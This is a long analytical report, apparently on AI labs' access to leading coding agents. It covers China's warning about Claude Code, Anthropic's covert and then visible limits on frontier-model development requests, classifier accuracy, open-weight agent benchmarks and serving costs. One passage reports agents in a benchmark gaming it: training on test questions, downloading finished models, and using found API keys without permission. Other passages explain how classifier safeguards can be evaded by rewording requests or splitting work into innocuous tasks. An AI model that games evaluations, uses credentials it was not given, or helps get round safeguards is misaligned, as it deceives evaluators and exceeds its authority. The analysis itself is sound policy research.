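China's industry ministry then warned on 8 July that Claude Code contained a back door and could send users' data to a remote server without consent. The ministry named only certain versions and told users to uninstall them or upgrade, though *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the warning as an instruction to companies to drop the tool. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter ChinAI, took the option to upgrade as a sign that officials knew developers might not want to give up Claude Code.

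A popular post on the Chinese forum Zhihu predicted that every big Chinese technology company would ban Claude Code within days, but Ding's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (ChinAI, 2026) found that not all of them had. Chang's *Beyond Claude Code* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were quickly adopting domestic tools such as ByteDance's Trae and Alibaba's Qoder. The research firm IDC put Qoder's share of the Chinese market for AI coding at 47.6%, but Ding suspects that this figure reflects what companies provide rather than what their programmers use.

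The Zhihu post made the same point about in-house tools, which the companies' own programmers rarely used. Without Claude Code, the programmers would have to use these tools, and their feedback would improve them. Zhang blamed the weakness of Chinese models partly on the same lack of feedback, because few people relied on them for important work. An effective ban might therefore slow a Chinese lab at first but help it build a better agent later, much as Google hoped to improve its own agents by keeping most of its engineers off Claude Code.

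## Limits inside the model on AI-development requests

A leader can also sell its agent to everyone but make it less useful for one kind of work. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At launch, the model was meant to give weaker help with building leading language models, without telling the user. Protests led Anthropic to make the limits visible within two days, but it kept them and later applied them to Opus 5.5.

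### The passage in the system card

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It said in the launch announcement that classifiers would screen requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, and the user would get a notice. Anthropic described a fourth area only in the system card, a 319-page report on the model's tests and safeguards.

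The fourth area was "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable large language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for spreading a training run over many chips, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less well than it could, and the user would not be told. Anthropic named three methods it might use to weaken the answers.

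In the simplest method, software edits the user's request before the model reads it, for example by adding an instruction to keep the answer general.

Steering vectors change the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can often find a pattern v in these numbers that goes with a particular behaviour, by comparing the model's activity on texts that show the behaviour with its activity on texts that don't. Replacing h with

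h + αv

strengthens the behaviour if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative.

The third method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a common version, the extra parameters form two thin tables whose product is added to one of the model's large tables. A large table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers, while two thin tables of 10,000 by 8 and 8 by 10,000 hold 160,000 in total. The extra parameters therefore take little storage space, and a company can switch them on only for flagged requests.

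Anthropic expected these methods to have "minimal behavioral impact" on anything except frontier development, according to the longer extract that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It seems hard to weaken one skill without disturbing others. In the revised card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with signs of apparent distress, though the launched version did not increase those signs.

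Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is about 300 requests in a million, but the affected organisations could notice it much more. If they made up 0.1% of customers and each used Claude as much as the average customer, the limits would affect

0.03 / 0.1 = 30%

of their traffic. AI labs probably use Claude far more than the average customer does. At ten times the average, the share would be 3%.

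### Anthropic's reasons for the limits

The main reason given in the card is safety. Anthropic worried that its model might help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own with weaker safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Anthropic also wanted to enforce its competing-model clause against the labs most willing to break it. A limit inside the model applies to every account a lab opens.

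After the protests, Anthropic gave a third reason. A spokesperson said that the US and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The company did not want Claude to erode that lead, for instance by optimising chips that adversaries had developed.

These reasons would justify different limits. The concern about chips applies to Chinese developers but not to a university in Ohio. The safety concern applies only to labs with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. The limits made neither distinction, because they depended on the subject of the request and not on who sent it.

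### The reversal

Protests began within hours of the launch, from safety researchers as well as Anthropic's usual critics. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Nathan Lambert called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

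Anthropic gave way late on 10 June, the day after the launch, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologising. The next day it published a revised system card, in which flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, as they do in the other three areas. In Anthropic's apps, the switch is automatic and the user sees which model answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns the refusal category to the developer. Developers can then send the request to another model themselves or have Anthropic reroute it.

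This difference matters to a follower lab, which probably uses the API and may leave agents running overnight. An agent that receives a refusal may stop work until morning unless somebody has set up rerouting.

Visible limits catch more harmless requests than invisible ones. Anthropic explained in a statement, reproduced in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, that a visible limit has to be robust because users can probe it, and that this takes time to get right. Anthropic had been able to aim the invisible version more narrowly and launch it sooner, with very few false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might now see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

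Few people could have used the visible version in its first weeks, because the US order on foreign nationals kept Fable 5 off the market from 12 June until 1 July.

### The argument over secrecy

There is a reasonable case for hiding such a limit. Someone who wants to get past a visible limit can reword a request until the classifier no longer flags it, and a program can make thousands of these attempts. If the limit is hidden, they have to work out after each attempt whether the answer is worse than it should have been, which is slow and uncertain.

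Secrecy would probably have worked least well against the rivals that worried Anthropic most. Training code and chip software run at a measurable speed, so a well-equipped lab could compare Fable 5's work with an older model's and become suspicious if Fable 5's was no better. A student with one chip and no earlier results to compare would be much less likely to notice.

Without a notice, users also could not have reported mistakes, so Anthropic would have had to find the classifier's false positives by itself. A user who is told that a harmless request went to a weaker model can complain, and Anthropic can use the complaint to correct the classifier.

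The loss of trust could also affect far more work than the limits did. An engineer who asks for training code and gets something slow may not know whether the task is hard, the model made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic weakened the answer. If the limits affected one of 100 experiments that Fable 5 wrote code for, a researcher doesn't know which one and may have to check all 100. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he could not trust the model in his own field, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned".

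Anthropic had its own reason to want any drop in quality explained. In the same card, it assesses the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers. If a hidden limit also made research code worse, those developers would find it harder to recognise a model that was undermining their work of its own accord.

Tests of the model would also have become less reliable. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics worried academics could no longer benchmark Fable 5 properly. An evaluator who asked for a pretraining pipeline would have scored the weakened answer as the best the model could produce. The results would have understated how much AI can speed up AI research, which is one of the things safety researchers most want to know.

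Lambert had asked on launch day why Anthropic did not use a classifier, as it did for cybersecurity. When Anthropic switched to one, he praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz considered the limits legitimate, even if Anthropic's motive was partly competitive, and saw only the secrecy as a serious mistake. The visible version seems clearly better for honest users. They lose more requests to false positives, but they know which ones and can take them elsewhere.

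### Alignment and interpretability research

The question of which research the limits should cover remained open after they were made visible. Anthropic says its classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But researchers who study the safety of large models need much of the same code as those trying to make the models more capable.

Suppose an alignment researcher wants to test whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer. The researcher has to pretrain at least two models, one with the material and one without, and so needs a pretraining pipeline. An interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside a model, may need to run a very large one across many chips while recording its internal activity, which takes much of the same software as a training run. Both researchers would be asking for help with work on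 or close to Anthropic's list, although neither is building a competing product.

Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5 would become "a bit dumb" when asked to help with AI for Alzheimer's disease. Applying the limits to such work would stretch their stated scope, which covers leading language models and not every use of machine learning. At launch, the biology classifier was more likely to obstruct this work, because Anthropic was sending most biology requests to Opus 4.8.

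Nobody appears to have measured how much work outside researchers lost to these limits. Small-scale research still seems to have been possible. People in METR's November pilot used Fable 5 to speed up a fine-tuning script, and in TasteVal, Opus 5.5 designed experiments on pretraining small models. However, Opus 4.8 wrote the code in TasteVal, and outside evaluators sometimes get access with fewer restrictions.

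The limits are therefore more likely to affect researchers who work at close to the leading labs' scale. Few such researchers work outside the big companies. Those who do are mostly at nonprofit institutes and well-funded universities, and they do much of the public research on how large models are trained.

Organisations that work in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes for access to more capable models with fewer limits (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM*, in Russian, "Anthropic has forbidden Opus 5.5 to help develop LLMs"). Anthropic does not appear to have a similar programme for AI research. One would be harder to run, since an applicant could be both a safety researcher and a competitor, as OpenAI's safety staff are, but it could cover most academics.

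### What a rival gets after rerouting

When Anthropic reroutes a follower lab's request to another model, the lab still gets a strong agent. The table gives Anthropic's scores for Fable 5, for the model that took over its flagged requests in June, and for OpenAI's GPT‑5.5.

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT‑5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software projects) | 80.0 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
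| FrontierCode Diamond (difficult coding to production standards) | 29.3 | 13.4 | 5.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 84.3 | 82.7 | 83.4 |

The follower lost more when the work was harder. Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as Fable 5 on command-line tasks but got less than half Fable 5's score on the difficult coding tasks. It was also well ahead of GPT‑5.5 on two of the three tests, so a follower whose request was rerouted would probably not have done better by taking it to OpenAI.

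The earlier example of an agent that does half of a project at four times human speed, for a speed-up of 1.6, gives a rough idea of the effect on research. Suppose that a fifth of the agent's work, or a tenth of the project, falls under the limits. If the weaker model does that tenth at only twice human speed, the speed-up is

1 / (0.5 + 0.4/4 + 0.1/2) ≈ 1.54.

If Anthropic refuses those requests outright and people do the work instead, it is

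1 / (0.6 + 0.4/4) ≈ 1.43.

Rerouting slows the follower by about 4%, and refusal slows it by about 11%. The loss would be larger if the rest of the work had to wait for the affected tenth. For example, a lab with a fast data pipeline still can't start a training run without working software to spread the run over its chips.

The weaker model also improves over time. In July Anthropic released Opus 5, which *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes as close to Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, sent flagged development requests to Opus 5, which has no such limit itself, according to Darth Sahara. A follower that hit the limit in late September therefore got a model nearly as good as Fable 5, which Anthropic had been protecting in June.

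For this kind of work, rerouting has much the same effect as a longer release gap. The follower's best agent for building training systems was then Opus 5, about two months older than Opus 5.5. Anthropic can lengthen the delay by sending flagged requests to an older model.

### Telling a rival from a student

A classifier would have difficulty separating rivals from everyone else even if it were very accurate, because so few requests come from rivals. Suppose that 300 requests in a million really are for frontier development, a figure borrowed from Anthropic's estimate of affected traffic. A classifier that catches 95% of them flags 285. If it also wrongly flags just one in 1,000 of the other requests, that adds about 1,000 more. Then

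1,000 / (1,000 + 285) ≈ 78%

of the flagged requests are harmless. To be right more often than wrong, the classifier would have to make fewer than about three mistakes per 10,000 harmless requests. Anthropic does not appear to have published the real error rates for this classifier.

The classifier's mistakes would affect some users more than others. Somebody planning a holiday will almost never trigger it, but a student on a course about language models may do so every week. A typical exercise is to write a small pretraining pipeline, and a lab testing an idea on a small model before scaling it up needs nearly the same code. The number of chips is a better clue than the code, since students rarely have thousands of them. Some requests also reveal more about the sender than others. Darth Sahara gives the example of a request for a kernel (a small program that runs directly on an AI chip)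 for certain chips. If only Chinese companies use the chip, the sender is probably one of them.

Anthropic also charges customers for requests that a classifier stops before any output if the reason is biology, distillation or frontier development, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, which rely on sending many versions of a request to get past the safeguards. A large lab can easily afford it, though, and a student whose homework is wrongly flagged also has to pay.

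Most of the work in building a model doesn't look like frontier development. Engineers clean data, read logs, fix file formats, draw charts and write tests, as they do in any large software project. A follower can have an agent do all of this without disguising anything. Its engineers can also keep the overall plan to themselves and give the agent one ordinary task at a time, so that no single request shows what the work is for. A classifier that judges each request separately will miss this, but one that reviews a whole account over several weeks might catch it. Anthropic stores Fable traffic for 30 days, which makes such a review possible.

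Dividing up the work makes agents less useful to the follower, however, because they are most useful when they can see a whole system, as Claude did when it traced crashed training jobs at Anthropic to one obscure setting. If the agent sees only fragments, people have to design the system, put the pieces together and find the faults that arise between them. The limits may therefore be better at stopping a follower from handing over an entire project than at stopping it from getting help with the parts. This would matter more as agents became able to run whole projects by themselves.

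### Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and the other leaders

The limits were still in place in Opus 5.5, which extended them to a cheaper range of models. This was consistent with Anthropic's assessment that Opus 5.5 was equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research. In its notes on Opus 5.5's benchmark results, Anthropic says that Opus 5 completed the frontier development tasks on which the safeguards intervened, and that such interventions probably lowered Opus 5.5's scores.

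Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, probably has these limits too, though the evidence is less clear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says that Fable differs from Mythos primarily in those two areas. Neither statement rules out limits on AI development, which could apply to both versions. Anthropic also didn't mention the limits when it announced Fable 5, which certainly had them. It would be odd for the company to restrict Opus 5.5 in September and then release a stronger model without the restriction seven weeks later.

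Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced anything similar. In June, Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, even after the reversal, though it was judging all the filters together. Users would soon notice if another leader's model visibly refused to help with training code, but a hidden limit could go unnoticed for much longer. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's hidden limit only because the company disclosed it.

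If the other leaders have no such limits, a follower can send its flagged requests to their models instead. In June it would have had to settle for GPT‑5.5. By October it could use GPT‑6 Astra, which had outscored Fable 5.1 in Epoch's SDPO test, so Anthropic's limits may not have hindered it at all for some research tasks.

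## How well open-weight agents do coding and research work

A follower that every leader refuses to serve can still download an open-weight model and run it as an agent. On a broad index of ability in December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights. It matched the closed models on some public coding tests. But on the longest jobs in a comparison by Amazon, the best open-weight agent succeeded less than a third as often as the best closed one. On a test of machine-learning work, the best open-weight agent got about half the top score.

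### The models a lab can download

The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. It has about three trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. At its launch it scored above even OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra on one widely used index, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

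Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is the strongest American open-weight model. Elsewhere, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM‑5.3 in August, and the French lab Mistral released Large 4 in late October. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in the spring and has since released V4.1‑Flash.

Many of Alibaba's Qwen models are free to download, but the company launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A lab without access to the leaders' agents therefore depends on what a few other companies choose to release, although they can't take back weights that others have already downloaded.

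Weights alone don't reveal how a developer made a model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. A follower that only wants a working agent doesn't need the data or code.

### Short and long coding jobs

Amazon (2026) compared its open-weight model Ergo with seven other open-weight models and five closed ones. One test, AI SWE, belongs to a private set of tasks from Amazon's businesses, which the company keeps out of its training data. Ergo passed 65.4% of the AI SWE tasks on a single attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) put Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's.

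The table shows percentage scores from six of Amazon's coding tests. It includes Opus 4.8 for comparison because that was Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 came out in June.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 20.8 |
| AI SWE (private) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 40.8 |
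| FrontierSWE v2 (public) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 31.2 |
| ProgramBench (public) | 23.5 | 24.1 | 68.8 | 63.5 | 21.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 | 5.7 |

Kimi beat both of the newest Claude models on DeepSWE and came close to them on Terminal-Bench. On the last three tests, neither open-weight model reached half of the best closed model's score.

Ultra Long Horizon shows that a short lag can coincide with a large gap in ability. Ergo scored less than a third of what Fable 5.2 did but more than three times what Opus 4.8 did. It is therefore probably less than six months behind on very long jobs, but closed models improved so much in those months that Ergo still fails most of the jobs Fable 5.2 can do.

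Amazon ran most of these tests itself and has a model to promote, so the comparison between Ergo and Kimi deserves some caution. Closed models' wide leads over Ergo are easier to believe, since Amazon had no reason to exaggerate them. Amazon's score for Kimi on Terminal-Bench is also close to the 65.7% in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

Public tests can overstate a model's ability, because the tasks and their solutions may have been in its training data. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an example in GLM‑5.2, which Z.ai released in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software faults, against 89.6% for the best closed model. On PortBench, a private test in which the agent rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, it scored 41.7%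 against 80.1%. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One exception is Kimi K3, which in July came second only to Fable 5 on a private test of office work such as spreadsheets and presentations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). It scored 1543 to Fable 5's 1574 on the Elo scale used in chess, which means a judge would prefer Fable 5's work about 54% of the time. But Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

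### How many months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a closed model on public sale first scored at least as high on a combined index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo had 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The top model, Fable 5.2, had 368.

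A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights. The lag at that stage was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026, so there is no clear trend.

Other estimates of the lag are mostly longer. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The gap there is eight points, about the same as between GPT‑5 and GPT‑5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag, calculated from METR's tests of how long a task agents can complete. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. CAISI's estimates, based partly on private tests, are also at the high end.

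| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Combined index |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 months | Combined index |
| Epoch AI | The best at each date since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Combined index |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | 4.4 months | METR's tests of task length |
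| Barry | GLM‑5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Cybersecurity tests |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM‑5.2 | About 6 months | Public and private tests |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Public and private tests |

The choice of model explains some of the spread. Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than anything CAISI tested here, and may do better than its predecessors on private tests too. For a follower that can't or won't use a Chinese model, Ergo's six-month figure is more relevant.

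All these lags are measured from the date a closed model went on sale, but the leader's own staff may already have had it for months. Ordinary customers waited nine to fifteen weeks for a model as strong as Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's staff were that far ahead of customers again, a follower that relied on Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December would be using an agent five to six and a half months behind the one Anthropic's staff had. A follower that could still buy Claude would be nine to fifteen weeks behind.

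Even a lag of a few months can matter. The average lag Epoch reports is about as long as the time between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, and on the single task in METR's November pilot, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6.

### Tests closer to AI research

Few tests of AI research include open-weight agents. The best-defined task in such tests is post-training a small model. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a small model that has only been pretrained, one benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours on a single H100 chip. It uses four models and seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice. In March the best agent reached a weighted average of 23.2%.

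Some of the agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or generating training data with API keys they had found and had no permission to use. The last would be a particular problem for a follower lab, because its agent could distil a leader's model without anyone at the lab deciding to.

By November a closed agent was doing well on at least one of the small models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT‑5.6 Sol, raised the average score of Qwen3-4B from 4.5 to 36.5. The version that Qwen's own developers had post-trained scored 44.8, so the agent achieved

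(36.5 − 4.5) / (44.8 − 4.5) ≈ 79%

of their improvement. It beat them at the use of software functions, 93.5 to 84.0, but did much worse on creative writing, 13.6 to 49.2. A lab that wants a general assistant would still need people to do or direct much of this work. The paper also tests several post-training agents that run on the open-weight GLM‑5.2, so researchers are already trying open-weight models in this role.

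Amazon lists FrontierML among the science and machine-learning tests in its comparison. Opus 5.5 scored 57.5, Fable 5.2 scored 53.5 and GPT‑6 Astra scored 42.9. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 29.6 and Ergo scored 24.5. Kimi's score was only about half that of the best closed model, but much higher than Opus 4.8's score of 16.9.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test, which also ran on Opus 4.8, could do the engineering but not the research. Judging by FrontierML, a follower can now download an agent that is at least as good at the engineering, but that agent may not be any better at designing a convincing experiment.

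Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did a longer job that somewhat resembles research, building a simulator of human walking and the programs to train and test a controller for it. At first, the simulated person collapsed within seconds. Over 167 rounds of work and 420 reviews, the agent diagnosed problems from the results and revised the controller until the person walked for 11.2 seconds. When changes to the training reward failed to improve the arm movements, the agent ran a separate experiment on the simulator's physics. Moonshot chose this example to promote its model, and nobody gave a closed agent the same job, so it is evidence of what Kimi can do but not of how far Kimi is behind closed agents.

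No public test appears to compare open and closed agents at speeding up a training run. Anthropic has published results only for its own models. In April METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, but METR was trying to separate agents' contributions from people's. Epoch's SDPO test, which comes closest to reproducing a paper, covered only closed models.

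A follower could fill part of this gap itself. Running one agent on every combination in *PostTrainBench* takes

4 × 7 × 10 = 280 hours

on one H100, which is very little for a lab that trains large models. It could run an open-weight agent and a bought one side by side while it still had access to both.

### How errors add up on long jobs

A small difference in reliability becomes a large one over many steps. Suppose a job has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then

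pⁿ.

On a 10-step job, an agent with 99% reliability per step succeeds 90% of the time, and one with 98% succeeds 82% of the time. On a 100-step job, the figures are 37% and 13%. The two agents would score similarly on a benchmark of short tasks, although the first is nearly three times as likely to finish the 100-step job.

METR's tests measure something close to this. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that the model completes half the time. Mozilla puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and finds that closed models' horizons have doubled every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months then means that the best closed model can handle tasks

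2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open-weight one. If the closed model's horizon is 12 hours, the open-weight model's is about 6.9.

The next table shows what this would mean for tasks of different lengths, assuming the risk of a ruinous mistake is the same in every hour of work.

| Length of task for a skilled person | Closed agent succeeds | Open-weight agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
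| 1 hour | 94% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 67% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 30% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 2% |

The lag is 4.4 months in every row, but the closed agent's advantage grows from almost nothing to a factor of more than five.

A lab that leaves an agent working overnight will usually want a better than 50% chance of success. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes as more useful for deciding how much work to delegate without review. Assuming constant risk as before, the 80% horizons would be only 3.9 hours for the closed agent and 2.2 hours for the open-weight one.

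In July, the British and American government testing institutes had models attack a simulated company network, a long task in which each stage builds on earlier ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5, according to TechInformed. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts probably understate the difference in ability.

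It is uncertain whether the gap on long jobs will widen. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed labs may pull ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback. A company gets little of that feedback when users run its models on their own machines, although Moonshot gets some from customers who use Kimi through its API.

Mozilla's figures suggest the opposite, since open-weight models' time horizons have doubled every 3.9 months, faster than closed models' have. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But such forecasts easily go wrong. In *Prediction*, Dborin expected an open-weight model to be at the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

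### Why routine engineering suffers less

The formula for compounding errors assumes that nobody catches a mistake, but in routine engineering, software often does. If automatic tests catch nine out of ten faulty steps and the agent then corrects them, reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9% for the better agent and from 98% to 99.8% for the other. On the 100-step job, the better agent's success rate rises from 37% to 90%, and the other's from 13% to 82%.

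Tests help much less with research, because a training run can finish without errors and still lead to the wrong conclusion. A follower would therefore lose the least on jobs such as converting file formats, fixing a crashed data pipeline or drawing charts from logs, and the most on long series of experiments that nobody checks until the end.

Many routine jobs also stay equally hard from one year to the next. Once an open-weight agent can clean a dataset reliably, it can still do so after a better closed model comes out. Mozilla concludes that open-weight and closed models are both good enough for tasks of less than eight hours. The table above suggests that this is too generous for an unsupervised four-hour task, but it seems about right where tests or people catch most of the mistakes. Open-weight models have even been ahead on some kinds of ordinary programming. In July, Kimi K3 beat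 both Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Interconnects describes a similar division in the wider market, where open-weight models sharply cut the cost of a task once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. How much a follower loses by having to rely on an open-weight agent therefore depends on how much of its research consists of long jobs.

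In the earlier example of an agent that does half of a project, a follower lost about 11% of its pace when people had to take over a fifth of the agent's share. It would lose the same with an open-weight agent that did the routine work equally well but could not manage that fifth because the jobs were too long. Now suppose that the best closed agent does 80% of the project at eight times human speed, for a speed-up of 3.3, and that half of its share is too long for the open-weight agent. The follower's speed-up would be

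1 / (0.6 + 0.4/8) ≈ 1.54,

less than half of what the closed agent would give it. The lag in months could be the same in both cases.

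## What it takes to run an open-weight agent in place of a bought one

A follower that loses access to a leader's agent can have an open-weight one running within a day if it already has the chips. Setting aside the chips is the hard part. To support 500 researchers who used agents as much as OpenAI's researchers did in August 2026, a lab would need roughly 40 to 530 of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, depending on the model and on when the agents run.

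### From download to working agent

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The files for its predecessor, Kimi K3, take up 1.56 terabytes, and those for K3.1 Pro should be about as large because it has the same number of parameters. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the download takes

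1.56 × 10¹² × 8 / 10¹⁰ ≈ 1,250 seconds,

or about 21 minutes.

The lab then needs serving software, which loads the parameters into the chips' memory and shares the model among many users. Two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, could run Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published its weights. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran it on 32 H100s, an even older chip that vLLM doesn't list, using machines that cost $64 an hour. The model was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after the software started.

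A copy that works may still be slow. Lambda, another cloud company, published a basic set-up in which 16 B200s handled 32 requests at once, each at about 9 tokens per second. vLLM (2026) served 48 coding agents at about 63 tokens per second each on 16 of the newer GB300s. Tuning explains only part of the gap, because the two tests also used different chips and workloads.

Much of the tuning concerns text the model has already processed. An agent sends its whole session back to the model at every step. In the Claude Code sessions that the research firm SemiAnalysis recorded for its AgentX benchmark, the median request contained 142,000 tokens of input and produced 444 tokens of output. More than 96% of the input repeated earlier requests. A good server stores earlier calculations instead of redoing them, but doing this for hundreds of sessions takes a lot of memory. Pipeshift's *How to Use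 and Deploy Kimi K3* warns that Moonshot's own service is tuned for this and that a new installation may not get the same savings.

Adding a harness is easy by comparison. Lambda's guide shows how to connect Claude Code to a self-run Kimi K3 by changing a few settings. But Claude Code is Anthropic's software, so a lab that Anthropic has refused to serve would be safer with another developer's harness.

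### What the licences allow

DeepSeek publishes V4 Pro under the MIT licence, according to Alibaba Cloud's list of open-model licences, *开源模型协议条款说明*. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice, so it suits a follower well.

Kimi K3's licence also lets users run, modify and retrain the model for free, but Moonshot AI set conditions for large companies. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in 12 months. Many follower labs sell such access and earn more than that, but the condition doesn't apply to internal use, which the licence defines as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its underlying capabilities available to third parties.

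The licence's restrictions therefore probably don't apply to a lab that has Kimi write filtering programs and read its training logs, but they do apply to a lab that retrains Kimi and sells the result. It is unclear whether they apply to a lab that trains its own model partly on Kimi's answers and then sells access to that model, since customers might be getting some of Kimi's capabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence, which a lab would have to check separately.

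MiniMax's licence for its M2.7 model is stricter. BestHub reports that commercial use requires MiniMax's written permission, and that the licence defines commercial use to include paid services and any deployment of a modified version.

### Chips for 500 researchers

The best public figures on how much AI researchers use agents come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In mid-August, the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labour. For 500 researchers, this comes to

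500 × 3.1 = 1,550

agents running at once if they all run during office hours, or about 517 if the same work is spread evenly over day and night.

vLLM's measurements give the number of chips. They treat an agent and any helpers it starts as a single session.

| Model | Sessions served | GB300s needed, office hours only | GB300s needed, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
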